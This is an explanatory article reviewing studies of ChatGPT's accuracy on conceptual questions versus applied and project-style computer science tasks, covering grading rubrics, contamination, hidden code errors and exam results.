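# How ChatGPT performs on project-style computer science and engineering tasks compared with conceptual questions

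## The kinds of task and how answers are graded

ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, is a program that writes replies to users' questions and instructions. Students and teachers of computer science and engineering adopted it quickly. Early tests in those subjects found that it explained textbook ideas well but did worse when a task required applying them over many steps to particular data, code or designs. *The AI Companion in Education* (He, Aliasgari and colleagues, 2024) leaves plain conceptual questions out of its analysis because ChatGPT had so little trouble with them, and instead uses personalised and project-based prompts written for the study.

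Whether ChatGPT performs differently on projects than on conceptual questions depends a good deal on how those two categories are defined and how the answers are graded. It also depends on the version of ChatGPT.

### What ChatGPT is

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a large neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word. In the second stage of training, human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and ranked alternative replies to the same message from best to worst (OpenAI, 2022). OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings, then adjusted ChatGPT so that the reward model scored its replies highly.

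OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers, partly because this stage of training had no source of truth to check against. It also said that the trainers tended to prefer long answers that looked comprehensive. A reader can judge an explanation fairly well by reading it, but a fault in a program may show only when somebody runs it. The trainers' ratings may therefore have improved ChatGPT's explanations more than its code. This is a guess, and the launch post contains no measurement that would settle it.

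The first ChatGPT accepted and returned only text. It could write a program but not run one. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* and *Model Release Notes*; the last comes from Rojas (2026), *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

| Date | Version or feature | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Text only |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | A stronger model, for paying subscribers |
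| 6 July 2023 | Code interpreter | Runs code, with access to uploaded files |
| 25 September 2023 | Image input | Reads photographs and diagrams |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | About as capable as GPT-4 and much faster |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | Spends longer on reasoning before it replies |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | A stronger reasoning model, with tools |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | Switches automatically between quick and slow answering |
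| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Better at work across tools, spreadsheets and documents |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol; ChatGPT Work | A new main model; an agent for longer tasks |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Operates ordinary software on screen |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | The successor to GPT-6 Astra, at lower cost |

An agent is a language model that can run code, use files and tools, and continue from the results over many steps. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work as an agent that works across a user's apps and files and produces finished documents. InfoQ (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could install and test software and troubleshoot problems visible on the screen. OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra as a model for "your hardest projects" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

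A model can change while keeping the same version name. OpenAI updated GPT-4o many times under that name, and in January 2025 it moved the model's training data cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024. The model a person gets can also depend on their plan and which part of ChatGPT they use. According to OpenAI, from October 2026 the ordinary chat tab ran GPT-6 Sol for most paying users and GPT-6 Luna for free users, while ChatGPT Work and the coding agent Codex had a separate list of models. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so nobody can now repeat earlier tests of GPT-4o there.

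### One problem, several kinds of task

A networking problem illustrates the definitions. A data centre has to assign jobs to servers, but not every server can run every job. We can represent this as a graph with a dot for each job, a dot for each server, and a line wherever a server can run a job. The graph is called bipartite because its dots fall into two groups and every line runs from one group to the other. A matching is a set of lines in which no two share a dot, so each job gets at most one server and each server at most one job. A maximum matching has as many lines as possible.

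A *conceptual question* asks for a definition, a fact or an explanation of a general idea. For example, the paragraph above would be an acceptable answer to the conceptual question "What is a bipartite matching?"

An *applied problem* is a bounded task that requires using the concept to reach a particular answer. In one example, job A can run on servers 1 and 2, job B only on server 1, and job C on servers 2 and 3. If each job in turn gets the first free server, A takes 1, B has nowhere to go, and C takes 2. Moving C to 3 and A to 2 frees server 1 for B, so all three jobs can run. The chain from B through the occupied servers to the free one is called an augmenting path, and the standard algorithms keep looking for such paths until none exists. The answer, A–2, B–1, C–3, is the only maximum matching for this graph. A short program also counts as an applied problem. One of the prompts that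 He and colleagues set asked for Python code to create a bipartite graph and find a maximum matching.

A *project-style task* has many dependent steps and ends in a working product, analysis or report. An example is building and testing a tool that assigns jobs to servers using a private log file. The matching algorithm is a small part of the work. The tool must also read the file and handle damaged lines. If the log doesn't record which servers can run which jobs, the builder has to infer this from memory sizes and past failures. Real servers often run several jobs at once, but a matching allows only one job per server. One remedy is to enter each server once for every free slot. The builder must then test the tool. An early mistake can affect every later step. If the tool misreads the memory column, for example, it can find a correct maximum matching for the wrong graph. Project requests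 also leave many details unstated, and according to OpenAI, the 2022 ChatGPT usually guessed what an ambiguous request meant when it should have asked.

An *open-ended task* has many acceptable answers, so a grader judges the quality of an answer instead of checking it against one correct answer. "Recommend a rule for which jobs should wait when the servers are full" is open-ended, and an answer could take half a page. Most projects are open-ended to some degree, though building a tool to a very tight specification may hardly be open-ended at all.

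Finally, a *personalised question* depends on data, code or circumstances that are not publicly available. It can be a single line, such as "Why did last Tuesday's backup job wait six hours?", asked with the log supplied. This label can apply alongside the others, which is easy to overlook when a study's personalised prompts are also its long ones.

Published studies rarely sort tasks in exactly this way. He and colleagues used twelve types, and their conceptual type ("understanding and explaining concepts and knowledge") is close to the definition here. But their code generation type covered both writing code and designing pipelines for software development, so a ten-line function and a large piece of a project could both be classed as code generation.

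### Why a gap in scores has several possible causes

Go from explaining a matching to building the tool, and at least five things change together.

| | Explain what a matching is | Match three jobs to three servers | Build the tool from the private log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | One paragraph | A few steps | Dozens of dependent steps |
| Novelty | Textbooks print the answer | New graph, familiar method | Unfamiliar file and local rules |
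| Acceptable answers | Many wordings of one idea | One | Many designs |
| Outside data | None | None | The log file |
| Checking | Quick for anyone who knows the definition | A few seconds | Running tests and reading code |

Suppose a version of ChatGPT scores 95% on the explanations and 55% on the tools (the numbers are invented). The gap could have several causes. The model may be able to explain the concept but not apply it. It may also apply the concept correctly but make a mistake somewhere in a long chain of routine steps, or fail to open the file. A grader with one particular design in mind could also have marked down a good alternative.

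Unlike the other factors, ease of checking can change a score without any change in the quality of the answers. A tired grader may miss a subtle error in a fluent explanation but will notice a program that crashes, which would exaggerate the gap between conceptual questions and projects. The gap can also look smaller than it is when nobody has time to go through a large project and its faults stay hidden.

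To find the cause, a tester has to change one thing at a time. For example, pasting the log into the prompt removes the need for file access. Even so, it is hard to change only one thing. Going from three jobs to thirty makes the task longer, but the larger graph is also harder for a person to check and may well have more than one right answer.

In *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 5,579 questions from 50 courses at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The models did better on Master's courses than on Bachelor's courses, but this was due to the kinds of question rather than the level of the course. The Bachelor's questions contained more mathematical derivations, where the models were weak, while the Master's questions contained more text and code.

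### Bloom's taxonomy

Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers used long before ChatGPT, sorts learning tasks by their mental demands into six levels: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. Defining a bipartite graph involves remembering, while explaining why it can't contain a triangle involves understanding (two of the three corners would have to be in the same group, and no line may join them). Finding the matching for jobs A, B and C is application. Working out from the log why certain jobs keep missing a server is analysis, choosing between two scheduling methods is evaluation, and building the tool is creation.

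The levels match the distinction between conceptual questions and projects fairly well, but they do not measure length, so an application question may take one line or fifty. Two learning sciences researchers labelled 207 of the EPFL questions by hand and placed most of them in the first four levels. Question banks like this therefore provide little evidence about evaluating and creating, the levels where most projects belong.

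He and colleagues also tied their ratings of an answer to the taxonomy's levels, matching correctness to remembering and understanding, for example, and completeness to evaluating and creating. This use of the taxonomy is harder to defend. A scheduling tool can be complete and still assign jobs wrongly, and that lack of correctness is a fault in what was created, even if its maker remembers everything relevant about graphs.

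### Autograders, rubrics and partial credit

An autograder is a program that grades an answer by comparing it with a key or by running tests on it. Multiple-choice questions need only the key. For a matching function, the autograder runs the code on graphs that the test-taker has not seen. A graph can have more than one correct answer. If job C can also run on a fourth server, for example, the graph has two maximum matchings. An autograder that stores only one of them will reject the other. It can accept both by checking that the answer has the right number of lines, that every line is in the graph, and that no two lines share a dot.

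Tests catch only the errors their author thought to check for, and they are little use for grading an explanation or a design. For those, and sometimes for code too, graders use a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. For example, He and colleagues gave code full marks for completeness only if a user could run it without further changes.

Either a person or another model can apply a rubric. The EPFL study put 2,119 open questions to two models in eight ways of prompting, so people would have had to grade more than 30,000 answers. Borges and colleagues used GPT-4 instead, so it also graded its own answers. On a sample that people graded too, GPT-4's marks were on average about 2.75% higher than theirs. That bias is small compared with a gap of tens of points, although an average can hide larger errors in both directions.

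GPT-4's grades were correct (1 point), mostly correct (0.66), mostly incorrect (0.33) and incorrect (0). This partial credit can change the score considerably. If four of ten answers are correct and six are mostly incorrect, the score is 40% when only correct answers count, but (4 + 6 × 0.33) / 10, or about 60%, with partial credit. For projects, the choice of grading method can change the score drastically. Suppose a rubric divides the scheduling tool into eight equal parts and only the file reader is faulty. The tool scores 88% on the rubric, but it may score zero on a test that runs the whole tool on the real log and checks the assignments. Both scores are valid, but comparing concepts graded one way with projects graded the other would mean very little.

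A project can also fail in ways that a single answer cannot. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that early testers saw the new models get stuck in unproductive loops and abandon assignments too soon, though OpenAI said it had made substantial changes in the last days before the launch. A grader has to decide in advance how much credit to give a partly finished tool.

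Grades also depend on how many attempts a model gets and how those attempts are counted. The 2022 ChatGPT could fail a question and then answer it correctly after a slight rewording, so a single attempt is a noisy measurement. Some testers count a success if any attempt is right. When OpenAI introduced the model o3-pro in June 2025, it used a stricter rule, counting a question only if all four attempts were right. If a model has an 80% chance of success on each of four independent attempts, the lenient rule gives 99.8% and the strict one 41%. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figures would be closer together, but the choice of rule can still make the same model look dependable or erratic.

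### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a test question or its answer. A high score may then reflect recall of that item. On conceptual questions, recall is hard to distinguish from learning. Many textbooks define a bipartite matching, and a model that has learned the definition from them has done roughly what a student does. The difference is clearer on applied problems, where a model that has memorised the matching A–2, B–1, C–3 may fail if one edge of the graph changes.

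Publication dates help rule out contamination, but only up to a point. A question first published in March 2024 could not have been in the training data of the original GPT-4o, but it could have been in the training data of the model with the same name a year later. ChatGPT has also been able to search the web since 2023, and finding an answer online during the test inflates its score just as having seen the answer in training would.

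Private data is the stronger safeguard, since a model cannot have memorised the contents of an unpublished log. The type of task may still be familiar, because public code includes many programs that read log files. Replacing a textbook graph with a private log also makes the task depend on outside data, so a lower score could come from either that dependence or the novelty of the data.

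## An expert test of personalised and project-style prompts

He et al. looked for questions that ChatGPT would get wrong so that they could study its errors. They wrote the kind of prompts a university teacher might set, ran code that ChatGPT gave them, and rated the answers on five scales. They presented the results in May 2024 at EDUCON, an engineering education conference, and concluded that ChatGPT recalled and explained basic material well but struggled to apply it to unfamiliar problems, designs and data.

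### Choosing the prompts

The team tested ChatGPT on seven undergraduate subjects: data structures and algorithms, networking, machine learning, data analytics and visualisation, computer architecture, databases, and probability and statistics. The twelve task types ranged from writing and debugging code to tutoring, technical design and making slides. In each round, the team put 35 questions to ChatGPT, five per subject, and sent follow-up messages where these might help. They then refined the prompts and tried again until they had at least ten unsatisfactory answers.

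He and colleagues list fifteen failures in detail, excluding conceptual questions. They do not report how many rounds it took to find these failures or how many prompts ChatGPT answered well.

He and colleagues say they used GPT-3.5 because students could use it without a subscription, but they probably didn't use it for every prompt. Two of the fifteen failures involved uploaded files. Free users got file upload and data analysis in May 2024, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4o and more tools to ChatGPT free users*, and The Decoder's *OpenAI upgrades free ChatGPT with internet access and more* confirms that only the paid version had these features before then. The team had already submitted the paper on 23 April. Somebody on the team almost certainly had a paid account, where GPT-4 had been the default since August 2023, so GPT-4 may well have produced some of the answers. The model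 can be identified only roughly, as ChatGPT of the GPT-3.5 era.

### The reliability score

Each answer received a rating from 1 to 5 on five factors, which the team combined into a reliability score:

R = 0.4 × correctness + 0.2 × usefulness + 0.2 × clarity + 0.1 × coherence + 0.1 × completeness

Dividing R by 5 gives a percentage, and an answer needed 90% to count as satisfactory. Because the lowest rating is 1, the lowest possible score is 20%. Correctness is factual accuracy, and usefulness is how much of the answer a user could use without adding to it. Clarity covers readability and supporting evidence. Coherence is how well a reply follows from the conversation, and completeness is how much of the request the answer covers.

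The pass mark is lenient in some cases. An answer with a correctness rating of 4, which allows up to 20% of the information to be inaccurate, still passes at 92% if its other ratings are perfect. An answer with a completeness rating of 1, meaning less than a fifth of the work is there, also passes if its other ratings are perfect, though in practice a rater would probably mark it down for usefulness too. He and colleagues do not report how many people rated each answer or how closely the raters agreed. This information matters more for a subjective rating such as usefulness than for checking a sum.

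These are the fifteen failures, from lowest score to highest. The last column shows whether the team thought the answer was better than what a search engine would have found.

| Prompt | Correct | Useful | Clear | Coherent | Complete | Score | Better than search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal subtraction | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 42% | No |
| Insights from an uploaded spreadsheet | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 50% | Yes |
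| PyTorch data loader | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 52% | Yes |
| Coin on a grid | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 52% | No |
| Radix sort and its memory use | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 72% | No |
| Binomial distribution, home security | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 76% | Yes |
| Facial-recognition database | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 76% | No |
| Bipartite graph and maximum matching | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 78% | Yes |
| Decoding a MIPS instruction | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 78% | Yes |
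| Slides on the Transformer | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 78% | No |
| Plot of malware and harmless files | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 86% | Yes |
| Column chart with error bars | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 86% | Yes |
| Triplets that sum to zero | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 86% | No |
| −20.5 in binary floating point | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 86% | Yes |
| Data model for an online bank | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 88% | No |

The fifteen answers averaged 4.5 for both clarity and coherence, 3.8 for completeness, 3.2 for correctness and 3.0 for usefulness. The typical failed answer was easy to read and followed the conversation, but it contained errors or left the user with a lot to do. This is probably the study's most useful finding for students, because they can recognise a clear explanation long before they know enough to check it.

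The two tutoring prompts show the danger of wrong answers that users find useful. The answer on the binomial distribution (the probabilities of getting each number of successes in a fixed number of trials) was rated 5 for usefulness but 2 for correctness, which means that more than half of it was wrong. The team remarked that users found such answers useful even where the result was incorrect, and concluded that ChatGPT "performs well as a personal tutor". That seems too generous, because a learner who finds a mostly wrong explanation useful is worse off than one who finds it confusing.

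### Code with hidden errors

The failure with PyTorch, a Python library for building neural networks, came near the end of a longer conversation. He and colleagues first asked ChatGPT to help build a network and ran the resulting code on their own data. Next they asked for a class, a reusable block of code, to read a file with 10,000 rows and four columns of features. That code looked right. Then they asked how to split the data into a training part and a validation part, which is held back to check the trained network. That answer also looked right, but it failed when they ran it.

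The code had two faults. First, ChatGPT had split the data in a common way that did not work with the custom class from the previous step. A PyTorch data loader normally fetches rows from the dataset by number, so the split has to divide the row numbers, as PyTorch's `random_split` and `SubsetRandomSampler` do. Second, the code did not convert the file's category labels into numbers. When the team pointed out the errors, ChatGPT produced a corrected version.

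Both faults occur where the new code has to work with either the class from the earlier step or the contents of the file. The same code might have run without trouble on a standard dataset with numerical labels. This is the paper's closest example of how a project can go wrong even when each piece looks fine, but it's a single case, and further messages fixed the code.

The code in this answer did not run as written, yet it got a 5 for completeness, which contradicts the team's own rubric. A rating of 1 would lower the score from 52% to 44%.

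After a crash, the user at least knows that something is wrong. *Programming Language Techniques for Bridging LLM Code Generation Semantic Gaps* (2025) separates errors of form, such as bad indentation, from errors of meaning, such as a call to a library with the wrong parameters or a reference to a nonexistent variable. A compiler or a checking tool can catch simple errors of form before the program starts. Deeper errors may be found only when the program runs or when somebody analyses what it does.

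Code can run successfully and still contain errors. In *ChatGPT vs. Gemini*, a later study by two of the same team, Nguyen and Sayadi asked both chatbots to draw an ROC curve, which shows how a detector's rates of true and false alarms change as its threshold is loosened. To draw it, a program needs the detector's estimated probabilities. The code from Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 used the final yes-or-no decisions instead, so the curve was wrong. ChatGPT's code was nearly identical but did not have this fault. A student who didn't know that an ROC curve needs probabilities would have had little reason to suspect either version.

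Running code on more inputs can reveal errors that a smaller set of tests misses. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, which generates extra tests automatically, and applied it to HumanEval, a popular benchmark of short, self-contained programming problems. The extra tests exposed a good deal of wrong code that had passed the original ones. *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, reports that the enlarged test set was 81 times the size of the original and that measured pass rates fell by an average of 13.6 to 15.3%. These averages cover many models besides ChatGPT. The results show that errors can go undetected in short programs as well as in long projects.

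Extra tests can still miss a repair that treats only the symptom. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Spiess, 2025) describes a case in which GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, was asked to fix a crash in Microsoft's .NET software. Copilot added a superficial check on the bounds of the data and left the faulty algorithm unchanged.

Newer models still make such errors. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) examines 86,726 compilation and runtime errors from seven language models in four programming languages, and concludes that even the bigger commercial models often make simple mistakes with real consequences. This total doesn't give an error rate, because it doesn't include the programs that worked. The analysis also leaves out programs that ran but gave the wrong output, so it misses mistakes like the one in the ROC curve.

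### A spreadsheet, two database designs and a set of slides

The spreadsheet prompt is a personalised question in the strict sense. The file held several machine-learning models' results on undisguised program code and on code disguised in four ways. He and colleagues asked ChatGPT how much each disguise had worsened each model's results. ChatGPT repeatedly ran into problems with the Python environment it was supposed to use to analyse the file, and its answer scored 50%.

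The team classed this case under "technical glitches" and suggested starting a new conversation or restarting ChatGPT. The score is therefore weak evidence of whether the model could have interpreted the data. It was still a failure for the user, because ChatGPT could not open the file, but fixing it would take a more stable server and perhaps nothing more.

ChatGPT failed the database prompts in a different way. One prompt asked for an entity-relationship model of an online bank, which shows what the bank keeps track of, such as customers and accounts, and how these relate to each other. ChatGPT gave a simple, correct description but no diagram. The team considered a diagram essential and noted that ordinary teaching pages online include one, with labels for details such as how many accounts a customer may have. The answer scored 88%, the highest of all the failures.

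For the facial-recognition database, ChatGPT gave a broad overview without detailed guidance or sample code. A workable design would need to specify, for example, how to store the numerical description of each face and how to find the nearest match among millions of them. The answer received 5 for correctness and 1 for both usefulness and completeness, and still scored 76%. It contained no false statements, presumably because it made few specific claims.

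The slides on the Transformer, the neural network design behind ChatGPT, had the same weakness. ChatGPT could write plenty of text about the design when asked for a description, but the slides read like a hurried outline, and the diagram had overlapping parts. The slides scored 78%, with 5 for correctness and 1 for completeness.

These three answers are the paper's best evidence that ChatGPT of that era was weak at design and synthesis. However, the requests were very short, at least as the paper summarises them. None of the tasks involved dozens of dependent steps, a working product or a test that the product had to pass, so they are better described as open-ended tasks than as projects.

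### A coin, a subtraction and other short problems

In the coin question, someone throws a coin one inch across onto a table marked with a square grid of lines two inches apart, and the task is to find the chance that it lands inside a square without touching a line. The coin's radius is half an inch, so its centre must land at least half an inch from every side, within a central square one inch on each side. That smaller square covers 1 of the 4 square inches, so the probability is 1/4. He and colleagues found that ChatGPT, which scored 52%, produced a long argument that at first seemed sound but ended in the wrong answer.

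The lowest score, 42%, was for subtracting 07A4 from 5ED4 in hexadecimal. Hexadecimal numbers use sixteen digits, with A to F standing for 10 to 15. The subtraction requires no borrowing. Working from the right, 4 minus 4 is 0, D minus A is 3, E minus 7 is 7, and 5 minus 0 is 5. The answer is 5730, which a single line of Python could have computed.

Neither question is personalised. Zhao's *HW2 Review* (2022), for a course at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, contains the subtraction question in the same words, along with the answer. ICTS's *DTP-Math-Circle* (2022), a set of probability problems, contains the coin question word for word. The prompt about triplets that sum to zero matches a public exercise on the programming site LeetCode.

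It is harder to say whether ChatGPT had seen these questions in training. According to OpenAI, its knowledge stopped at September 2021 until web browsing returned in September 2023. The Hong Kong and ICTS pages are from 2022, but both problems probably circulated earlier. The coin puzzle is standard, and MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopaedia, works it out for both triangular and square tiles. The subtraction also appears in Wheaton College's *Solutions to Homework 3* (2026). Private data and an unusual design cannot explain why ChatGPT got these two wrong.

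Another of the short problems asked ChatGPT to translate 32 binary digits into an instruction for MIPS, a family of processors. The digits divide into fixed-length fields that decode to `add $t2, $s5, $t7`, which adds the numbers in two storage slots, called registers, and puts the result in a third. ChatGPT confused the register `$t2` with `$a2`, so a processor following its answer would have put the sum in the wrong place. The answer still rated 4 for correctness because most of it was right, while the coin answer, with its long and partly sound argument, had rated only 1. In another attempt at the MIPS problem, ChatGPT divided the digits in the wrong places and got the wrong registers or the wrong instruction.

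The triplets problem reversed the usual pattern, because ChatGPT could do the task but failed to explain it. It wrote correct code to find the triplets. When asked about the code's time complexity, meaning how the running time grows as the list gets longer, it started with the correct answer but then reasoned its way to an incorrect one.

### What the averages cover

He and colleagues report an average reliability of 73% across subjects and 72% across task types. Both averages include only the fifteen failures, so they are not success rates. Averaging the failures within each subject, and then averaging the seven results, gives 73%. Doing the same by task type gives 72%. Since every answer that reached 90% was satisfactory and therefore left out, these averages would have stayed below 90% however good ChatGPT had been.

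The success rate is unknown. If the fifteen were all the failures and came from a single round of 35 prompts, ChatGPT succeeded 57% of the time. If they came from ten such rounds, it succeeded 96% of the time. Even with the full count, the rate would be little guide to how ChatGPT performs on ordinary homework, because the team was refining its prompts to provoke failures.

The rankings rest on very little evidence. The team calls data analysis ChatGPT's "toughest task", but the only data analysis prompt among the fifteen is the spreadsheet task affected by the broken Python environment. Machine learning ranked as one of the hardest subjects based on the PyTorch code and the slides. Only seven of the twelve task types appear among the listed failures.

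For a comparison between concepts and projects, the test's most important gap is its lack of conceptual questions. The team dropped them after what it calls examinations, without giving any scores. Its members had used ChatGPT a good deal, and their impression may well have been correct. But they searched for failures only with personalised and project-style prompts. If they had refined conceptual prompts as persistently, they would surely have found some bad explanations too, since the triplets conversation produced one without anybody looking for it.

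The failures also show no clear pattern by task length. Nine of the fifteen are bounded problems, such as a calculation or a short piece of code, and they average 69%. The other six, covering charts, data analysis, designs and slides, average 77%. These scores don't support the view that ChatGPT was worse at the larger tasks, though an average of failures can't show that it was better at them either.

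### How far the weights decide the ranking

The facial-recognition design scored 76% and the PyTorch code 52%. The design was rated 5 out of 5 for correctness and 1 for completeness, while the code was rated 1 for correctness and 5 for completeness. Both received 1, 5 and 5 on the other three criteria. The scores differ because correctness has four times the weight of completeness. With all five criteria weighted equally, both answers would score 68% (17 out of 25).

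With equal weights, the coin answer and the slides would also score 68%, and the spreadsheet would tie with the subtraction for last place at 56%. The nine bounded problems would average 77% and the six larger tasks 75%, leaving almost no difference between the two groups.

He and colleagues say that the weights suit their own setting and that others may change them. Weighting correctness heavily makes sense for a tutor, since students may memorise false statements, but it is harder to justify for a project. Someone who needs a database and receives a correct paragraph about databases still has almost all of the work to do, which the 76% figure does not reflect.

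The last column of the table suggests the same problem. The team judged ChatGPT better than a search engine for the PyTorch code, which scored 52%, and the spreadsheet analysis, which scored 50%, but no better for the bank's data model, which scored 88%. The score would have been a poor guide for a user choosing between ChatGPT and a search engine.

### The ratings on Bloom's taxonomy

The team also graded ChatGPT on the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy. They rated it "excellent" at remembering, "good" at understanding, and "poor" at evaluating and creating. On applying and analysing, they praised how it handled complex concepts but found it limited on unusual problems, particularly in data analysis, visualisation and computer architecture.

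These grades are a summary judgement and do not follow from the published scores. The top grades are for the skills that conceptual questions test, but the analysis left those questions out. The team's link between its ratings and the levels would roughly reverse the order of the grades. Among the fifteen failures, correctness, which stands for the lowest levels, has a lower average than coherence and completeness, which stand for the highest. The "poor" grade for creating fits the thin database designs and the slides much better than it fits any of the numbers.

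### A second test with fixed questions

Nguyen and Sayadi avoided several of these problems in their comparison of ChatGPT-4 and Gemini Pro 1.5. They collected more than 100 cybersecurity questions from textbooks, lectures and a professional certification exam. For the main scores, they gave each model one attempt per question in a fresh conversation, and they switched off ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats. Their score uses new weights of 30% each for technical accuracy, usefulness and relevance, and 10% for depth of analysis.

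ChatGPT-4 scored 97% on questions about fundamentals, 96% on code generation and 96% on 45 cryptography questions. The gap between the conceptual and applied scores was only one percentage point. However, ChatGPT-4 is a stronger model than GPT-3.5, and the programs were mostly small scripts. Both ChatGPT-4 and Gemini still made arithmetic errors with large numbers and with long binary or hexadecimal sequences.

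Nguyen and Sayadi also set a few small projects. In one, ChatGPT-4 had to train a program to recognise malicious software from measurements of a computer's hardware. The program reached 97% accuracy, close to what the researchers who published the data had achieved. But the code also imported a library called `ace_tools`, which was an empty placeholder on the public Python package index. ChatGPT explained that the library was a custom tool for displaying tables in its own environment. A student who checked only the accuracy would not have noticed the import, and Nguyen and Sayadi worried that an attacker could exploit such imports to spread harmful software.

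One of their experiments is relevant to the thin database designs. They asked ChatGPT-4 for a Python program to detect SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into an ordinary input field. The first answer scored 74%. They then added that the program was for a website built with the Django framework, should log the attacks it found, and should raise few false alarms. The new answer scored 94%, and four similar trials also brought noticeable improvements. The request for a facial-recognition database, at least as the paper summarises it, did not specify the number of faces, the speed required, or whether the user wanted an overview or working code.

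## Exams and question banks sorted by type of question

A question bank is a fixed set of questions with known answers, usually from old exams and homework. Unlike He and colleagues' search for failures, it can provide a success rate for each type of question. In ChatGPT's first two years, several groups tested it on such questions. They generally found that it did better on easier and more familiar questions, but its successes and failures didn't split neatly between explaining an idea and applying it.

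### Results by type of question

In *ChatGPT in the Classroom* (2023), Joshi, Ataullah and colleagues gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, 645 computer science questions. Of these, 427 came from American university exams in algorithms, operating systems, databases and machine learning. Another 100 came from GATE, India's national entrance exam for postgraduate engineering, and 118 from LeetCode. The team compared each answer with a published solution and marked it correct, partially correct or incorrect. ChatGPT got 56.9% fully correct.

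| Type of question | Fully correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 19 of 25 | 76.0% |
| True/false | 49 of 65 | 75.4% |
| Short or long written answer | 88 of 151 | 58.3% |
| Coding (exams only) | 14 of 26 | 53.8% |
| Multiple choice | 72 of 174 | 41.3% |
| Numerical | 34 of 86 | 39.5% |

The top row seems to contradict the idea that ChatGPT was bad at design, but it covers only 25 questions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 89%. These were also exam questions, which a student answers on paper in a few minutes. A design question of this kind probably asks for something like a data structure with certain properties, which nobody has to build or run.

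ChatGPT's accuracy varied as much by subject as by question type. It got 84% of written answers right in operating systems and 30% in databases. All the design questions came from algorithms and operating systems, and across those two subjects it got 70% of written answers right. Comparing design questions with only those written answers shrinks the gap to 6 percentage points, or one or two questions out of 25. Accuracy on numerical questions is still low at 32%, so ChatGPT does seem weak at calculation, but much of the rest of the ranking may come from the mix of subjects in each question type.

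Random guessing would get about half of the true/false questions right, which makes 75.4% less impressive than it looks. The multiple-choice row includes questions with several correct options, where a guess rarely works, and all 100 GATE questions, some of which were fill-in-the-blank.

Some errors were very small. One question asked for the determinant of a matrix with rows (22/5, −6/5) and (−6/5, 13/5). The determinant is the product of one diagonal minus the product of the other, so the correct answer is 286/25 − 36/25 = 10. ChatGPT answered 322/25, which is what you get by adding 36/25 instead of subtracting it. It probably used the right formula but made a sign error.

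In another question, ChatGPT had to list the nine numbers in a search tree in a particular order. It listed only eight and then chose an option that didn't match its list. Joshi and colleagues noticed a related problem in questions with several correct options. In most of ChatGPT's wrong answers to these questions, its explanation reached the right result, but it selected the wrong option. An autograder that checks only the chosen letter would give no credit for that reasoning.

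ChatGPT also failed some conceptual questions. One true/false item concerned breadth-first search, a method that explores a graph outwards from a starting point. The statement was that a directed graph must contain a cycle if the search meets a point it has already processed, which is false. If arrows lead from S to A, from S to B, and from B to A, the search can process A first and meet it again from B, but the graph has no cycle because no route leads back to where it started. ChatGPT got this item wrong, although it gave well-framed answers to some harder questions.

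The coding row excludes 118 LeetCode questions, on which ChatGPT did much better. Including them would raise the coding score from 53.8% to 73%, close to the top of the table.

ChatGPT solved 54.2% of a first set of 48 LeetCode questions on various topics, which the team entered without any introduction. It solved 92.8% of a second set of 70 questions, which followed a sentence telling ChatGPT that it was a computer science student preparing for technical interviews. Joshi and colleagues credit the added sentence for much of the improvement. However, the second set came from Blind 75, a well-known list of interview questions with solutions widely available online, so contamination, meaning that ChatGPT had seen the solutions in training, is at least as good an explanation. To separate the two, the team would have had to run the same questions with and without the sentence. The graders marked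 the other 22 answers in the first set as partially correct, so the 54.2% depends heavily on how strict they were.

### Writing an algorithm and tracing one

In *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) describe giving GPT-3.5 a full second-year exam on algorithms and data structures at the University of Tübingen in February 2023. The exam's figures were written as text in a typesetting language, so a model without image input could take every question. The researchers copied the answers by hand onto an exam sheet and submitted it with those of about 200 students. Ten teaching assistants who did not know about the experiment graded all the exams.

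ChatGPT got 20.5 points out of 40, half a point above the pass mark. It would have got exactly 20 if one grading assistant hadn't overlooked part of a mistake. The average student got about 24. GPT-4, which came out the following month, also got 24, but its answers, unlike ChatGPT's, weren't graded blind.

ChatGPT did well wherever the answer was pseudo-code, an informal way of writing down an algorithm. One of these exercises gave the students trouble. It was on dynamic programming, which builds the solution to a large problem from solutions to smaller ones. ChatGPT did badly on exercises where it had to show how a standard algorithm works on a given example, often by drawing a graph. The students found these exercises among the easiest in the exam. In one of them, ChatGPT drew a graph with many directed loops, although the correct answer could not, by definition, contain any.

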